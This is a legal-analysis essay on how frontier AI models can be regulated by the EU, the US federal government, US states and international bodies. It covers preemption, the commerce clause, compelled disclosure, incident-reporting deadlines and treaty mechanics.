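The EU treaties leave national security to each member state alone. Article 2 of the AI Act accordingly excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

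The word "exclusively" narrows this exemption considerably. A company that builds a targeting system and sells it only to the French army need not follow the Act. If the police later use the same system against ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public still has duties under the Act even if it also sells the model to a defence ministry. A member state could not exempt that developer merely by invoking national security. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), a case about orders requiring telephone and internet companies to keep data on their customers, the Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself put such an order outside EU law.

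Despite the territorial limit, a jurisdiction's rules can reach work done abroad. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models on the EU market to appoint a representative in the EU, and their duties under the Act cover development work done outside the EU. For example, a developer that trained a model in Texas must document that training to sell access in Spain.

American airlines challenged a similar rule in a case the Court decided in 2011. The EU had required airlines to surrender emission permits for every flight that landed in or left the EU, including for fuel burned over the Atlantic and America. The airlines argued that this regulated foreign airspace. The Court upheld the scheme because it applied only to aircraft that chose to use European airports. By the same reasoning, the AI Act regulates access to the EU market, though it takes account of what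 happened before the product arrived there.

A rule for foreigners can be lawful and still not work. The EU suspended its emissions trading scheme for most intercontinental flights soon after the Court of Justice upheld it, because other governments objected. The Commission cannot send inspectors into an AI company's San Francisco office without American consent. It can fine the company and keep its model off the European market, but that threatens only a company that wants European customers.

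The Act's requirement to have a copyright policy is harder to justify as a condition of market access, because a recital extends it to training outside the EU. Copyright is normally territorial, so American law governs the copying of a book in Texas. The EU can respond that it only requires companies selling in Europe to have a policy. But a developer can object that requiring a policy of following EU law when training in Texas has the same effect as applying that law there, and that a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

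### What Congress may regulate

Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, but one of them is very broad. Article I lets it regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States". In Wickard v. Filburn (1942), the Supreme Court allowed a federal limit on wheat growing to cover an Ohio farmer who fed much of his crop to his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national price.

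Congress's power over commerce does not extend to conduct that is not economic. In United States v. Lopez (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because the conduct had too little to do with commerce. The FRONTIER Act is worded to stay within this limit. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers foundation models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" and developers who operate in such commerce.

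The bill covers models that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, and this would probably survive an objection that such models are not in commerce. Building one takes billions of dollars, chips from abroad and electricity, usually for the sake of a later product. Congress may regulate wheat that a farmer grows for his own use because of its effect on interstate commerce, and the same reasoning should cover these models.

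The duty on very large developers to hire a private assessor could be challenged using the 2012 case on President Obama's health care law. Five Justices thought that Congress could not use its commerce power to make people buy health insurance, because it may regulate commerce but may not compel people to enter it. But very large developers are already in the market, and governments routinely make companies pay for audits as a condition of doing business.

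The Constitution also stops Congress from giving orders to state legislatures, though Congress can regulate private people and displace state rules that interfere. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court applied this limit to strike down a federal statute that prohibited states from authorising sports betting. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is worded as an order to the states: no state "may adopt or enforce" certain laws. Murphy suggests that such wording is constitutional if the clause in substance gives private companies a right to be free of further duties. Section 9 gives developers that right, and most of the bill regulates them directly, so Section 9 would very likely survive a challenge under Murphy.

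### What the states may regulate

A state legislature can make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its people unless the federal Constitution, a valid federal law or the state's own constitution prevents it. California could therefore regulate frontier AI without a constitutional clause granting it power over AI, trade or technology.

Courts have long read an unwritten limit into the commerce clause. Even when Congress has not acted, a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or place a burden on interstate trade that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Critics of state AI laws rely on this limit. A draft federal statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, would have Congress find that a patchwork of state rules on the design, training and release of models places undue burdens on interstate commerce, particularly for start-ups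 and open-source projects.

That would be a good reason for Congress to act but a weak ground for a lawsuit. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), pig farmers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so the law in effect regulated how farmers in states such as Iowa housed their pigs. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge. No Justice accepted the farmers' main argument, that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. Four Justices would have let the farmers try to prove that the law's burden on interstate commerce was excessive.

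State laws on frontier AI are easier to defend than the pork law. They apply equally to local and out-of-state companies, and many of the companies they affect are headquartered in California. A developer can also write one safety framework that meets several states' requirements, whereas a farmer must rebuild barns to comply with the pork law. The commerce argument against state AI laws would be stronger if two states made contradictory demands, such as one requiring developers to publish test results that the other required them to keep secret.

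### The objection to compelled disclosure

The First Amendment binds both Congress and the states, so a rule that violates it at one level would also violate it at the other. It protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Most American frontier AI rules require developers to publish or report something, so the most important First Amendment objection to them is that they compel speech.

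The First Amendment may limit outright restrictions on models. Mark and Scher think that it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in the 1990s who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed with him that computer code can be speech, but the litigation left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for models to survive if it has proper procedural safeguards. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

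Courts reviewing disclosure rules start from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). A lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and Ohio disciplined him because he had not mentioned that they might still owe costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. A government may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's purpose and not unduly burdensome. Courts demand a much stronger justification for requiring other kinds of disclosure.

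In two 2024 decisions, the federal appeals court for the western states relied on free-speech protections to limit what California can make companies report. The same court would hear most challenges to Californian AI laws. In X Corp. v. Bonta, it held that California probably could not make large social media companies report how they define and treat hate speech, extremism and misinformation, because the reports forced them to take positions on contested political questions. In NetChoice v. Bonta, it ruled against a duty on online businesses to assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful material, because the duty required them to give an opinion on what content harms children.

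A developer would compare a published safety framework with these reports, since it also requires a company to identify dangers and describe how it judges them, and people disagree bitterly about catastrophic risk from AI. The government would reply that the framework concerns the behaviour of the company's own product, as a drug company's safety data does. Whether a model can help somebody make nerve gas is a technical question that has an answer, even if nobody yet knows it, and investigating it doesn't require a political view.

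The government has the better argument when it requires developers to report measurements and incidents. A report that a thief copied a model's weights is factual, and under the FRONTIER Act it goes confidentially to a regulator. The requirement to publish a framework is easier to challenge, and would be more so if a legislature also made developers estimate the probability of a catastrophe or declare that their models threaten humanity. The bill lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, which eases their burden, but they could still claim that the remaining text is compelled opinion.

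### Three state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

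New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and later amended, imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 builds on both laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes its main addition, an independent auditor who checks whether developers follow their own policies. The bill passed almost unanimously and was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision in mid-June. By July, the Office of Rep. Trahan was saying that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause was "aimed" at the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

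The three laws overlap heavily with the federal proposals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act closely tracked the states' requirements, including a yearly review of the framework and a 30-day deadline for publishing any major change. The federal government and the states therefore disagree more about who may add requirements later than about what these companies should do.

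### From the Senate vote to the floor proposal

Two Republican attempts in 2025 to have Congress block state AI laws failed. The first was a ten-year moratorium on such laws in a large budget bill, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on 1 July. In November President Trump and Republican leaders in the House tried to attach a ban on such laws to the yearly defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

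On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In it he told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He also asked the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws.

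A president can direct the government's lawyers, but his order cannot repeal a state statute. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, made this objection within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration could reply that it did not claim to repeal anything, because the Task Force would ask judges to strike laws down, which judges have the power to do. On that reading, the order depends entirely on the Task Force's legal arguments, and the pork case had already weakened the first of them.

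The threat to broadband money is legally doubtful. Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, but the Commerce Department may not have the power to add a condition about AI laws to a programme that Congress created to extend internet access. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue and that his counterparts from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected.

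The White House had more success with persuasion. In February 2026 it wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The letter had no legal force, but the bill died in the Senate after passing its House committee without dissent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

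In March the White House asked Congress for a statute. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the White House framework, which would override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep their general laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The administration also opposed a new federal body with power to make rules for AI in general. States would thus lose much of their authority, and no comparable federal regulator would take it over.

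The first lawsuits were over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers and users of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take reasonable care against discrimination by algorithm. Broadband Breakfast reports that both xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department challenged the law. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in June found no sign that the administration had gone to court over a state AI law, perhaps because the Department had joined xAI's case rather than starting its own. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. No court had ruled before the law was replaced, so the case did not settle any question about state power.

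The June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that companies would use it to challenge other state measures in court. The FRONTIER Act followed in July with its narrower clause, and in November Trahan proposed changing that clause to set a minimum standard, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

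Both sides have practical arguments as well as legal ones. Broadband Breakfast cites an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate on 1 December at which CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent rules cost small companies most. Fiefia argued that states can try out different approaches for Congress to learn from. He also criticised the three-year freeze as "a lifetime in AI". That criticism applies to the June draft, but the July bill's clause has no expiry date.

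On 22 November, the state governors suggested that the federal government handle risks of national and international scope, while states keep authority over uses of AI in fields they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Catastrophic risk would fall to the federal government under this division, so the governors' position is more favourable to a federal frontier law than one might expect from the fight over preemption.

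### Can an agency's statement displace state law?

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can displace state law expressly, in words like those of Section 9. Courts can also find that Congress displaced state law by implication, because federal law occupies a whole field, nobody could obey both laws, or the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

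On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation displaces a law like Colorado's original AI Act by implication wherever the two conflict. The argument, which came from Executive Order 14365, is that no company can obey both such a law and the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. On this reasoning, a state that makes a developer alter truthful outputs to avoid discriminatory results makes the developer deceive its users.

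EPIC replied in its comments of 31 July that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The case law mostly supports EPIC. In Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency cannot displace state law unless Congress has given it that power. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection had won damages under state law because the drug's warnings were inadequate. The FDA had said in the preamble to a regulation that its approval of a label overrode such lawsuits, but the Court gave that statement no weight and upheld the award. An FTC policy statement would carry no more force than that preamble, and judges would decide for themselves what "deceptive" means.

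The theory still has a narrow use. If a state ordered a chatbot to give false answers, a court might well find that the FTC Act forbids what the state requires, even without a statement from the agency. But a duty to take reasonable care against discrimination does not obviously require a false output, since a developer can correct for bad data or decline to sell the system for hiring. The theory also barely applies to SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, which make developers disclose information about their models but do not regulate what the models output. By the end of November 2026, neither the FTC's argument nor the Task Force had led to a court ruling.

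### A 24-hour state deadline against a 72-hour federal one

Suppose a developer learns that somebody has stolen the weights of its frontier model. A state law gives the developer 24 hours to report the theft to the state. The FRONTIER Act would give it 72 hours to report to the Under Secretary. The Act also has a 24-hour rule for reporting to a law enforcement agency, but it would not apply here because nobody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

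Assume first that Congress has passed Section 9 as introduced, and the state adopts its law a year later. The clause expressly covers reports to a state about the theft of model weights. The state would be imposing a new obligation on a developer, and none of the exceptions, such as those for child protection and for rules on users of AI, would apply. The state might argue that a deadline is procedural and the clause bars only "substantive" obligations, but this argument is weak because the law makes the developer file a report it would not otherwise owe the state. So the developer may wait until Thursday and file only with the Under Secretary.

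The answer is less clear if the state law is older than the Act. Section 9 bars "new substantive obligations" but does not define "new". The word could mean later than the Act, so that older laws would remain in force, or additional to what federal law requires, in which case the 24-hour deadline would be barred. The developer would cite the sponsors' summary, which targets three laws that states had already written. The state would answer that judges apply the text, and that an obligation in force for a year is not new in any ordinary sense. The state's argument is slightly stronger.

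Section 9 would leave the state some role even if the state's own deadline no longer applied. The state's attorney general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the Under Secretary, and could sue a developer that failed to file them. But Section 9 would apply from the day of enactment, whereas the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive reports, and the first safety frameworks would not be due for a year. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside audits of AI companies, welcomed the bill in a statement on Capitol Releases but asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready.

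The clause also applies more broadly than the federal duties meant to replace state law. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal reporting duty covers only developers of models above the computation threshold. If someone stole an efficient but dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the developer would not have to report the theft under the federal rules, and no state could pass a new law requiring a report.

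The floor proposed in November would almost certainly allow the 24-hour deadline, because reporting on Tuesday instead of Thursday gives the authorities two more days to act. The developer would have to meet both deadlines, and could do so by sending the same report to both offices on Tuesday. A state deadline of 96 hours would be preempted.

Some state laws would be harder to compare with federal law because they are stricter in one respect and laxer in another. For example, a state might set a shorter reporting deadline than federal law, such as 24 hours, but require reports only about incidents that have killed somebody. If courts compare the laws one provision at a time, the state deadline survives for deaths and the federal rule covers everything else. If they compare whole laws, the state law might be displaced entirely. Broadband Breakfast lists who decides what is "more protective"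 as an open question, and the drafters could remove most of the doubt by specifying that laws be compared one duty at a time.

Butler suggested at the December debate that Congress could pass a strong law and leave direct clashes to the ordinary rules on conflict. The state would probably win under that approach too. In 1963 the Supreme Court let California reject avocados with less than 8 per cent oil, although federal rules treated some of them as ripe, because growers could satisfy both sets of rules by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. A developer can likewise satisfy both deadlines by meeting the earlier one. The developer's best precedent is Geier v. American Honda (2000), in which federal regulators had deliberately given car makers a choice between airbags and other devices, and the Court would not let a state remove it. The developer would need evidence that Congress chose 72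 hours to give companies time to investigate, and not simply as the latest acceptable time to report.

Without a federal statute, the 72-hour deadline disappears and only the state's remains. The developer could still go to court, but it would probably lose. The FTC Act has nothing to do with incident reports, the pork case defeats most of the commerce argument, and the compelled-speech argument is weak because a confidential report of a theft is almost purely factual. The state would need some connection with the developer, such as an office or customers there, but a frontier developer has customers in every state. From January 2027, such a company could have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. It would probably write one report and meet the shortest deadline, so one state's deadline could in effect apply nationwide until Congress set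 a different one.

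## International bodies: power that depends on the consent of states

International bodies have only the powers that states give them, usually in a treaty, and a state that never accepted the treaty normally has no obligations to the body. Congress can settle a disagreement between California and New York, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China or the companies they host.

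International rules also take an extra step to reach a company. A valid international rule normally imposes duties on states, which must then use their own law to impose duties on developers, whereas a valid federal statute imposes duties on a Californian developer directly. An international rule may fail because the body that made it has no power over the state, or because the state accepts its duty but does not act on it.

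The European Union is the main exception, because its regulations apply to companies directly. No worldwide body has a power like that over AI.

### Implied powers and the principle of speciality

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator between Israel and the Arab states. The UN's founding treaty, the UN Charter, has no provision on whether the UN can claim compensation from a government responsible for such a death, so the General Assembly asked the UN's main court for an advisory opinion.

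The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) concluded that the UN has an implied power to bring international claims for injuries to its agents. A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, while those of the UN depend on its purposes and functions. But the UN also has powers that the Charter does not mention if they are essential to its duties. The Court reasoned that the UN has to send people to dangerous places, and that they would be less independent if they had to rely on their own governments for protection. The UN also could not do its work if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together on every claim.

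The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, but four of the fifteen dissented on claims for the victim's losses. One of them, the American judge Green Hackworth, would have implied a power only where the UN needed it to use a power that the Charter expressly grants. His test is stricter than the majority's, which implies powers that are essential to the organisation's duties. Almost any power would help with a duty as broad as keeping the peace, so the limits of the majority's test depend largely on how strictly a court reads "essential".

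In 1993 the World Health Assembly, in which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote, asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given their effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. The WHO had authority to request opinions and had asked a legal question, but the question also had to arise within the scope of its activities, and the Court found that this one did not. The WHO could study the health effects of a nuclear explosion and prepare for them, but those effects would be the same whether or not the explosion was lawful.

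The health assembly had also argued that the only remedy for nuclear war is to prevent it. The Court accepted that the WHO may take preventive measures, but only those within its functions. It relied on the "principle of speciality", under which states give an international organisation limited powers for particular common purposes. It added that regulating weapons is a task for the UN itself. Otherwise a specialised agency could rule on the legality of any weapon that might interfere with its work.

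Some states pointed out that the health assembly had approved the request by the required majority. The International Court of Justice replied that a correct vote cannot validate a resolution that exceeds the body's powers (ultra vires). In Ross's terms, the assembly had procedural competence but lacked substantive competence. On the same day, the Court answered nearly the same question at the request of the UN General Assembly, which has a much wider remit.

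The opinion would make it hard for the WHO to regulate frontier AI in general. It could study whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice, or plan for an epidemic started with a model's help. But a rule on all large training runs would concern health only because an AI accident might injure people, as a war or a badly built bridge might. The WHO would have a better case for a rule on models trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses, because its constitution lets it make regulations to prevent the international spread of disease. Even then, a state could object that the rule was really about biological weapons.

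### What the UN can recommend and what it can order

All 193 UN members have a vote in the General Assembly, which can discuss almost any international problem. It decides important questions by a two-thirds majority and others by a simple majority. It can bind members on a few internal matters, such as their contributions to the UN budget, but otherwise it mostly makes recommendations. In March 2024, for example, it adopted a US-proposed resolution that calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Ignoring the resolution does not in itself break international law. Resolutions can contribute to customary law if states follow them consistently and come to treat them as obligatory, but this usually takes years.

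The UN General Assembly cannot give the bodies it creates powers over states that it lacks. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise the evidence each year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", and its mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

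The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, complaining that the panel went beyond the UN's competence. The complaint is weak because the Charter expressly lets the Assembly start studies and set up subsidiary bodies, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose a duty on anyone.

The UN Security Council can bind states. The International Court of Justice noted in 1949 that UN members must accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The Council has 15 members, and a decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Before it can impose measures on all members, the Council must find that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

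For most of its history the Council used this power in particular crises, for instance to impose sanctions on one government. But it responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 later that month with Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. The order had no end date and was not tied to a single country. Resolution 1540 (2004) ordered every state to adopt laws to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

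Critics say the Charter set up the Council to respond to emergencies, not to legislate. Many of the duties in Resolution 1373 came from a treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified by then, so the Council bound all states to duties that most had not yet accepted. During the debate on Resolution 1540, India warned that lawmaking by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. The veto makes this worse, because the five permanent members can block any rule they do not want applied to themselves.

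Supporters reply that all UN members agreed to the Council's powers when they ratified the Charter. The Charter does not restrict "threat to the peace" to a dispute between particular states, and the measures it lists are only examples. The Council also had a practical reason to adopt Resolution 1540, since existing treaties dealt mainly with weapons held by governments and a new treaty on terrorists would have taken years. Both resolutions passed unanimously, and most states have since reported to the Council on how they carry them out.

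The reply is convincing on legal power, but it does not give the Council authority over every global problem. The Council must still find a threat to the peace, and its measures must address that threat. It could fairly easily justify a duty to stop terrorists from stealing the weights of a model that helps to make nerve gas. A code on bias in hiring software would be far outside its power. A duty to report large training runs falls between these two cases, since most such runs have so far harmed nobody.

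### Rules that take effect unless a state opts out

Some specialised UN agencies can make rules without asking every member to ratify each one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes safety standards for international flights. An elected council of member states adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of all the members disapproves. A state that cannot comply must notify ICAO of the difference between its practice and the standard. States have no such choice over the high seas, where the ICAO convention applies the organisation's rules of the air.

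After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted a standard in November 2015 that requires airlines to track their aircraft every 15 minutes over the ocean. The standard began to apply three years later, in November 2018. Even a quick and uncontroversial decision can be slow to take effect, largely because airlines need time to prepare.

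WHO members use a similar procedure for the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to disease outbreaks. A change to the regulations binds every party that does not reject it or enter a reservation in time. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly approved amendments that, among other things, created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency". States had until 19 July 2025 to reject them.

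The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations one day before the deadline. Its health department argued that they would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. This was a poor reading of the text, because the regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. But a state can opt out without a good reason, so the United States had no duty to follow the amendments when they took effect for most other parties on 19 September 2025.

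An AI agency with this kind of power could act faster than a treaty conference, because a state's silence would count as consent. This power would work best for rules that most governments find useful and few care enough to resist, such as a common form for reporting incidents. It would be much less reliable for a rule that slowed down the leading developers. If a hundred countries accepted a limit on training and the United States or China opted out, the limit would not apply to many of the companies it was meant for.

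Neither ICAO nor the WHO could decide on its own to become an agency that regulates frontier AI. ICAO can regulate the use of AI in cockpits and air traffic control because it affects flight safety, but under the principle of speciality it could not supervise the training of chatbots. States would have to amend an existing treaty or write a new one.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty can cover nearly any subject, and no state has to join. Signing one usually shows only that a government supports the text and may ratify it later. A state takes on the main duties once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force.

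The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires its parties to ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, doing so on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

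The convention is therefore not yet in force. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, explains that it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and takes effect at the start of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories, including three members, had ratified on 31 December 2026, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027.

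The EU's own treaties also require the European Parliament to consent before the EU ratifies an agreement like this. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

The convention requires its parties to address the risks that private companies create, but lets them choose between applying its main obligations to those companies and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database records three different declarations. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, Norway will apply them but names no particular law, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. A European developer's duties will therefore still come from the AI Act. The convention creates no duties for American developers, because the United States has signed but not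 ratified it.

For frontier AI, the convention's scope may matter more than its slow start. It generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore do little about a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it private. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

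Some European politicians want a treaty closer to an arms control agreement. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution on AI. *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the resolution calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The vote may influence the Commission, but it does not oblige any government to negotiate.

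### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and the Chinese government has spoken favourably of it (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to avoid misunderstandings, compare methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other directly about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

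These are plans for talks, and nothing published by December 2026 shows that either government accepted a legal duty to share test results or report an incident. If China learned of a dangerous model and said nothing, the United States could complain about bad faith but could not point to a rule China had broken.

The Shenzhen meeting produced one firmer statement. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".)

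An oral promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to the whole of Greenland. Norway later occupied part of the island, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that Ihlen's answer had bound Norway. But the Danes had asked a precise question and had a written record of a precise answer. The only record of what was agreed in Shenzhen is one side's summary in a television interview, which does not define a decision or say what human involvement requires, so a court would probably treat it as a political understanding.

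### How a treaty reaches a company

Countries differ in how they bring treaties into their own law. In Britain, ministers can ratify a treaty, but it normally doesn't change anyone's rights or duties at home until Parliament legislates. A treaty the EU concludes binds its institutions and member states, but a court can apply a provision directly only if it is clear and needs no further measures.

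The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but American courts will not enforce a treaty as domestic law if it only commits the government to act in future. Such a treaty, which the courts call "non-self-executing", would not by itself impose enforceable duties on an American developer, even after the Senate had approved it by a two-thirds vote and the President had ratified it.

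The leading case is Medellín v. Texas (2008). The International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to review the convictions of José Medellín and 50 other Mexicans because the police had not told them that they could contact their consulate. The US Supreme Court accepted that the judgment bound the United States under international law, but held by six votes to three that it was not enforceable in a Texas court and that President Bush could not make it so by sending a memorandum. Congress would have had to pass a statute.

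The federal appeals court in Washington reached a similar result for a Security Council resolution in Diggs v. Richardson (1976). The resolution called on states to avoid dealings that would recognise South Africa's rule over Namibia. The plaintiffs sued to stop US officials from dealing with South Africa over the import of Namibian seal furs. The court held that the resolution gave the plaintiffs no right that a judge could enforce.

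Ministers who have a general statutory power to carry out UN decisions must still stay within that power. The British government used such a power, in a 1946 Act, to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists under Resolution 1373. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court quashed the order because freezing assets on mere suspicion went further than the resolution required, and the Act did not clearly authorise such a serious interference with people's rights. Parliament passed a temporary statute about two weeks later. Britain's duty to the UN had not changed, but the people whose assets were frozen could still challenge the order because domestic law did not clearly authorise it.

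An international body can deal with companies directly. A mining company that wants to explore the deep seabed, for instance, signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. But it does so voluntarily, with a state as its sponsor, and a frontier AI developer needs no such contract to rent a data centre in Texas.

### Four attempts to require notice of a training run

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper on the website of LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from common international rules on the oversight of computing power providers, model evaluations and incident monitoring. It suggests that international cooperation would be reasonable if, for example, governments wanted to know about any training run above 10^27 operations before it starts. It finds lower or mixed benefits in areas such as data privacy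 and bias.

The table shows four ways to create the duty. The developer is a Californian company that plans to begin a run of 2 × 10^27 operations on 1 June 2028.

| Method | States with a duty, and from when | Can the company face a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | None | No, unless a state copies the duty into its own law |
| Security Council resolution | All 193 UN members, from the date the Council sets | Only under national law |
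| Treaty with an amendable annex | States that have ratified, once the treaty is in force | Only under national law |
| Binding US-China agreement | The United States and China, from the date they choose | Only under national law |

The Assembly could act first, because no state has a veto there. The company could ignore the Assembly's resolution without breaking any law, though an insurer or a large customer might still ask whether the company had notified anyone.

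A Security Council resolution would cover the most states, including those with no frontier developers. It could pass only if the United States and China each voted for it or abstained. VOA reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so an American veto seems likely for now.

If the resolution passed anyway, the US government would need legal authority to enforce it. A 1945 statute lets the President carry out Council sanctions by restricting economic relations and communications with foreign countries, but that hardly covers requiring a report about a data centre in California. In October 2023, President Biden used another statute, the Defense Production Act, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had decided whether the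 Act allowed it. A later president could try the same approach if Congress had kept the relevant provisions in force, but a new statute would be safer.

The treaty would probably come too late for this run. If it copied the Council of Europe's rule on entry into force and received its last required ratification on 10 May 2028, it would enter into force on 1 September, three months after the run began. If it required both the United States and China to ratify first, either could delay it indefinitely. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China, two of the 44 named states that must ratify it, have only signed it.

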